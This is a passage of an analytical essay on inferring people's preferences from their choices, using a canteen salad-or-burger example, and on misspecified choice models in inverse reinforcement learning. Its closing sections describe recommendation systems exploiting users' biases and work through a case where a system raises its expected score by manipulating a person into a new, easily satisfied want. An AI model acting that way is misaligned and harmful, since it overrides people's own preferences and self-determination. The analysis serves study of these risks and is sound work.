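This method treats what people say as the standard, but their answers can be biased too. Morewedge and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The watch list may show what they really want, or only what they would like to think they want. Model B of the diner is similar, since the salads ordered in advance are partly for show.

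The Facebook results are open to this objection as well. Users may have told the researchers that they valued both groups' posts equally because they were embarrassed to say otherwise. The results for friend suggestions don't fully answer this, because other people can often see who someone's friends are, while scrolling is more private. Even the results under time pressure could be explained by people in a hurry having less time to hide a preference. Still, the researchers' account seems more likely for users who sincerely reject the bias, and those users could reasonably ask the company to correct it.

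People may also be unable to explain their preferences. Morewedge and colleagues argue that someone can know that they prefer the nachos without knowing why, much as they can see that a salad is green without knowing how they see it. They therefore recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour. This is sensible, but the choice of weights is another normative assumption, and survey answers can't determine how much weight surveys should get. A company that gives more weight to clicks, for example, trusts its users' impulses more.

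An adviser can at least avoid the most obvious distortions by asking in private, varying the order of the questions and repeating them in different situations. For the diner, that means asking about the burgers both a day ahead and at the counter. If the diner stands by the salads both times, the adviser has a good reason to recommend salad. If the answers change with the situation, as Joe's did, the adviser still has to decide which answer to trust.

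## Testing the advice and acting under doubt

Whichever answer the adviser trusts, they should test the resulting advice before giving it. Researchers usually test a choice model by hiding some of the data and checking how well the model predicts it. Suppose we fit models A and B to 150 of the diner's lunches and test them on the other 50. Both models give salad the same probability at every lunch, so they get the same score. But we would still recommend salad if we used model A, which treats present bias at the counter as the source of error, and the burger if we used model B, which treats a wish to look virtuous as the source.

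Even a difference in scores can mislead. If a supporter of model B adds data on what the diner had for breakfast, B may predict better than A. A supporter of A could add the same data, so B's better score is evidence that breakfast matters but doesn't settle whether the early salads were for show.

### Tests that don't rely on prediction

Nobody can observe a person's true preferences, so we can't test the inferred ones more directly by comparing the two. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people what they truly prefer doesn't solve this, because researchers could be wrong about the biases in people's answers and never find out. They therefore test their methods on simulated people. At the canteen, we could simulate diners who have model A's present bias and check whether our method recommends the dish each one really wants.

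A method that assumes model A will pass that test easily. If we give it simulated diners who follow model B, it will fit their orders perfectly but recommend salad to people who want burgers. Simulations should therefore include people who break the method's assumptions. These simulations show how much harm a wrong assumption would do, but not which simulated diner the real one resembles.

We can also check whether the advice stays the same when the frame changes. The logit rule fails this test because it recommends salad a day ahead and the burger at the counter. Both A and B pass, but so would a rule that always recommended the burger. The test would miss a bias that is equally strong in every frame. It can also reject good advice if what the diner wants depends on when they order.

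Agreement between different methods is better evidence, as long as the methods don't share a mistake. Suppose two methods each pick the right one of two dishes 70 percent of the time, and we start with no idea which dish is right. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 70 percent. A model that subtracts present bias and a language model that learned about present bias from psychology papers may well agree on salad, but both rely on the same researchers' view that impatience is a mistake.

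Finally, we can explain the advice and see whether the person accepts it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that infers a person's preferences from their demonstrations of a task, then states them in plain language so the person can correct them. But people may accept whatever they hear. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants changed their choices to fit a standard principle as often as they changed them to fit its opposite.

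Testing rival explanations would help show whether people's acceptance of an explanation is good evidence for it. We could tell some diners that they give in to temptation at the counter and others that they order salads in advance to impress colleagues. Acceptance would be weak evidence if 80 percent of each group accepted the explanation they were given. It would be much stronger evidence for the first explanation if 80 percent accepted that one and only 30 percent accepted the second, although the first might just be more flattering.

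### Provoking the bias

Some biases may show up only when someone interferes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, such as slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the results. If a machine pays out 60 percent of the time but the user registers only half of the wins, they will play exactly like an unbiased user whose machine pays out 30 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell two such users apart just by watching, if both users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way.

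Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the paper's model, a user who is confident in a machine perceives most of its failures as successes, and may keep playing an inferior machine for ever. An observer can test for this by making the favourite machine fail many times in a row and seeing whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can make the test's error rate as low as they like by extending the run of failures.

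The test doesn't work for the user who misses half of the wins, because that user recognizes failures just as an unbiased user does. It also assumes that the user is one of two precisely described types, whereas a real person might stay with a failing restaurant because they like the owner. An adviser who deliberately makes someone's choices fail also harms the person they are supposed to help.

### When a slightly wrong model does great harm

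No model of how people choose will be exactly right. A model is misspecified when the link it assumes between preferences and behaviour differs from the real one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small misspecification can cause a large error in the inferred preferences.

Hong and colleagues show that a model can describe people's choices almost perfectly and still lead to a badly wrong inference about their preferences. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). An analyst who assumes the logit rule sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 have a quirk that makes them wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough,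 the logit rule still describes these people almost perfectly, yet the analyst infers that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar quirk exists for any set of observed choices from a continuous range. They think it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the choices that the analyst happened to see.

They also prove a reassuring result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it says that raising the value of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Then

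expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c measures how sharply choices respond to preferences. For a logit choice between two dishes, c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) over the preferences we consider possible. If no dish ever has more than a 90 percent chance, c is 0.09 and 2/c is about 22. A D of 0.01 then limits the typical error in the difference in value to about 0.47. That wouldn't reverse a difference of 1.386.

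The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Their experiments, though, were consistent with the assumption. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and they collected data from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour.

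That is encouraging, but the researchers improved their model by mixing in the players' actual behaviour, which they could do because they knew where the landing pad was, and an adviser doesn't know the goal. Not knowing the goal also limits the use of the bound, because D compares the assumed and real behaviour of a person with the *true* preferences. Suppose model B is right and the burger is better by 0.847. Given that preference, model A with b at 0.7 predicts salad on 36 percent of advance orders, when the real figure is 80 percent, so D is large. Model A still fits the orders perfectly if we infer the wrong preferences, so we can't measure D from the quality of our predictions.

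### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mistakes about the planner are harmless. They consider three common assumptions: that people always choose the best action, that they follow the logit rule, and that they maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (maximum causal entropy).

| Assumed planner | Harmless errors if we need to rank every plan | Harmless errors if we need only the best plan |
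|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Logit rule | Wrong amount of random error | Any real planner that chooses the best action most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong size of bonus | No simple description |

So the logit rule can tolerate a fair amount of carelessness. But if model A is right, the dish the diner orders most often at the counter is the worse one, so the real planner falls outside the range the rule tolerates.

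None of the three assumptions tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. A small example, adapted from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows why. A person can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or take a detour in two stages, worth r₁ and r₂. They take the detour 73 percent of the time, so under the logit rule it is worth 1. If we assume that they count the second stage at 0.90 of its value, then

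r₁ + 0.90 × r₂ = 1

Many pairs of rewards satisfy this equation. Suppose the real discount factor is 0.89:

| r₁ | r₂ | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 901 | −1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| −899 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

All three rows explain the walks equally well. But if we inferred the rewards in the last row and then used them with the correct discount factor, we would tell the person to go straight home. Advisers often change the discount factor this way, since removing present bias means replacing the person's b with 1.

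Rewards of about 1,000 are hard to believe for someone who takes the detour only 73 percent of the time. If we restrict r₂ to between −10 and 10, the value at 0.89 stays between 0.9 and 1.1. Skalse and Abate accept that their results describe the worst case and that ruling out some reward functions could help, as long as we don't rule out the true one. The lunch example is also less sensitive to errors than the walk example. In model A, salad's advantage is 1.386/b, so a wrong b changes its size but not its sign.

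In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. If salad is actually better than the burger by 0.01 and we infer that the burger is better by 0.01, the numerical error is tiny but the ranking is backwards. Inferring that salad is better by 100 when it is better by 1 is a large error, yet the ranking is right. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all plans the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions.

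They also prove that small errors in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with preferences. For example, a diner who orders salad 51 percent of the time and one who orders it 49 percent of the time get opposite advice. Neither diner loses much by following wrong advice, but the discount result is more worrying because the loss there can be large.

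Later work extends these results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine them with an analysis of what cannot be inferred from behaviour even when the model is right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, the inferred reward keeps a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an error term for wrong beliefs about the situation, which adds to the usual error from limited data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone exploring films on a streaming service.

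Misspecification can also reverse the result when people compare answers from a language model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, in which people choose b over d 98 percent of the time, d over c 94 percent, and c over b 64 percent. No set of logit scores can reproduce this cycle. The average log-odds favour the group containing a and b, but the best-fitting scores favour c and d. These scores aren't obviously wrong, because c and d also win about 52 percent of the comparisons between the groups if we weight each comparison by how often it would arise.

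### How sure the adviser has to be

Suppose the tests leave both A and B standing, and let p be the probability that A is right. With b at 0.7, salad is better by 1.98 if A is right and worse by 0.847 if B is right. On average, salad is the better recommendation when

p × 1.98 > (1 − p) × 0.847

which means when p is above 0.847/2.827, or about 0.30. With b at 0.5, the first number is 2.77 and the threshold falls to about 0.23. An adviser who considers the two models equally likely should therefore recommend salad in either case.

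We can't infer p from the 200 lunches, because both models fit them equally well. We have to get it from other evidence, such as the diner's answers, or from general knowledge about people.

The calculation also assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same in both models, but the orders don't determine the exchange rate between them. The logit rule measures utility by how reliably someone acts on it, which may be a poor guide to how much they benefit. If a unit in model B were worth three units in model A, the threshold would rise to 0.56, and an adviser who put p at 0.5 would have to recommend the burger.

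### Asking, or leaving the choice alone

A more cautious adviser could give advice only when all the plausible models agree. For instance, both A and B imply that the diner should take the cheaper of two identical salads. This approach avoids choosing p or an exchange rate, but it produces no advice about salad and burgers. The adviser must also decide which models are plausible. If we included the versions of A and B with reversed signs, the models would never agree.

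Asking the diner a question is often better. If p is 0.4, recommending salad is better than recommending the burger by 0.28 per lunch on average. Learning for certain which model was right would gain another 0.51. An answer that pointed to the right model 80 percent of the time would gain 0.25. But an answer that was right only 60 percent of the time would gain nothing, because we would recommend salad even after an answer in favour of B, which would lower p only to 0.31.

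*Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that methods for choosing questions often select the one that most reduces uncertainty about the person's reward function. This can waste the person's time. Finding out whether b is 0.5 or 0.7 would tell us more about the diner, but would change the advice only if p were between 0.23 and 0.30.

The adviser can also let the diner choose. The next table compares the average loss per lunch from each approach when b is 0.7. The last column covers the possibility that the diner really wants salad when ordering ahead and a burger at the counter, and only occasionally orders the other by mistake.

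| Approach | Model A is right | Model B is right | Wants differ between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad every day | 0 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Burger every day | 1.98 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leave the choice alone | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

If only A and B are possible, leaving the choice alone is never best on average, because it amounts to mixing the two dishes. It can be best if the last column is also possible. With probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, leaving the diner alone has an expected loss of 0.47, compared with 0.51 for salad and 0.67 for the burger. The table probably understates the case for leaving the diner alone, since the diner may have had good reasons for some of the apparent slips, and many people value making their own decisions.

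### Using biases to steer people

A model that separates preferences from biases can also help someone exploit the biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of a video relate to what the user enjoys, and five to tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. If R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and T is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

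chance of watching to the end = exp(−R² − T²)

benefit of watching = 10 − 100R²

where 0 is the benefit of doing something else. Suppose one video has R² = 0.05 and T² = 0.80, and another has R² = 0.15 and T² = 0.10. The user has a 43 percent chance of finishing the first, which would benefit them by 5, and a 78 percent chance of finishing the second, which would harm them by 5. A service that wants people to finish videos will pick the second.

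In the simulation, a service that had full information about its users and maximised viewing got them to finish 77 percent of videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. When a service chose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished 46 percent, with an average benefit of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested services that maximised viewing but started with information about only the users' tastes or only their weaknesses. Both got people to watch equally well, but the one that started with the weaknesses harmed users more until it had learned their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system is more dangerous with information about people's irrationalities than with information about their values, and that systems should learn values directly instead of deducing them from behaviour and biases.

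The simulation assumes that tricks have no value to users, so its result was almost inevitable. Every service that maximised viewing harmed its users on average, whatever it knew about them at the start, which also suggests that a service's goal matters more than its knowledge. The conclusion is still a problem for methods that subtract biases, because an adviser must learn what a weakness is before correcting for it.

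Armstrong and Mindermann propose a definition of when a system overrides a person's preferences. It assumes that the person's behaviour has been decomposed into a planner and a reward function. The system overrides their preferences if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that reward function. A manipulative advertisement would meet this definition if it led people to buy things they don't want, even if they bought them eagerly.

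The definition has no natural baseline, so a system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. A system could take complete control of a person's choices and still have low regret, as long as it chose well. They point out that a system serving an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take this control.

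A system might even have a reason to replace a person's preferences. Suppose the best it can do for their present wants is worth 0.5. It could instead give them a new want that is easy to satisfy completely, worth 1, and still achieve 0.499 for the old ones. If the system assigns a 1 percent chance to the new want counting as the person's real preference, manipulating them has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504, which is more than the 0.5 it could achieve otherwise.

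Whether something counts as overriding also depends on which decomposition we accept. Suppose the canteen abolishes advance orders, and the diner orders a burger on 140 of the next 200 days instead of 90. If model A is right, the diner's average loss rises from 0.89 to 1.39 per lunch, and the canteen has exploited their present bias. If model B is right, the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.25, and the canteen has freed them from having to impress their colleagues. A canteen that makes more money on burgers would have a reason to believe model B, and the diner's orders couldn't prove that model wrong.
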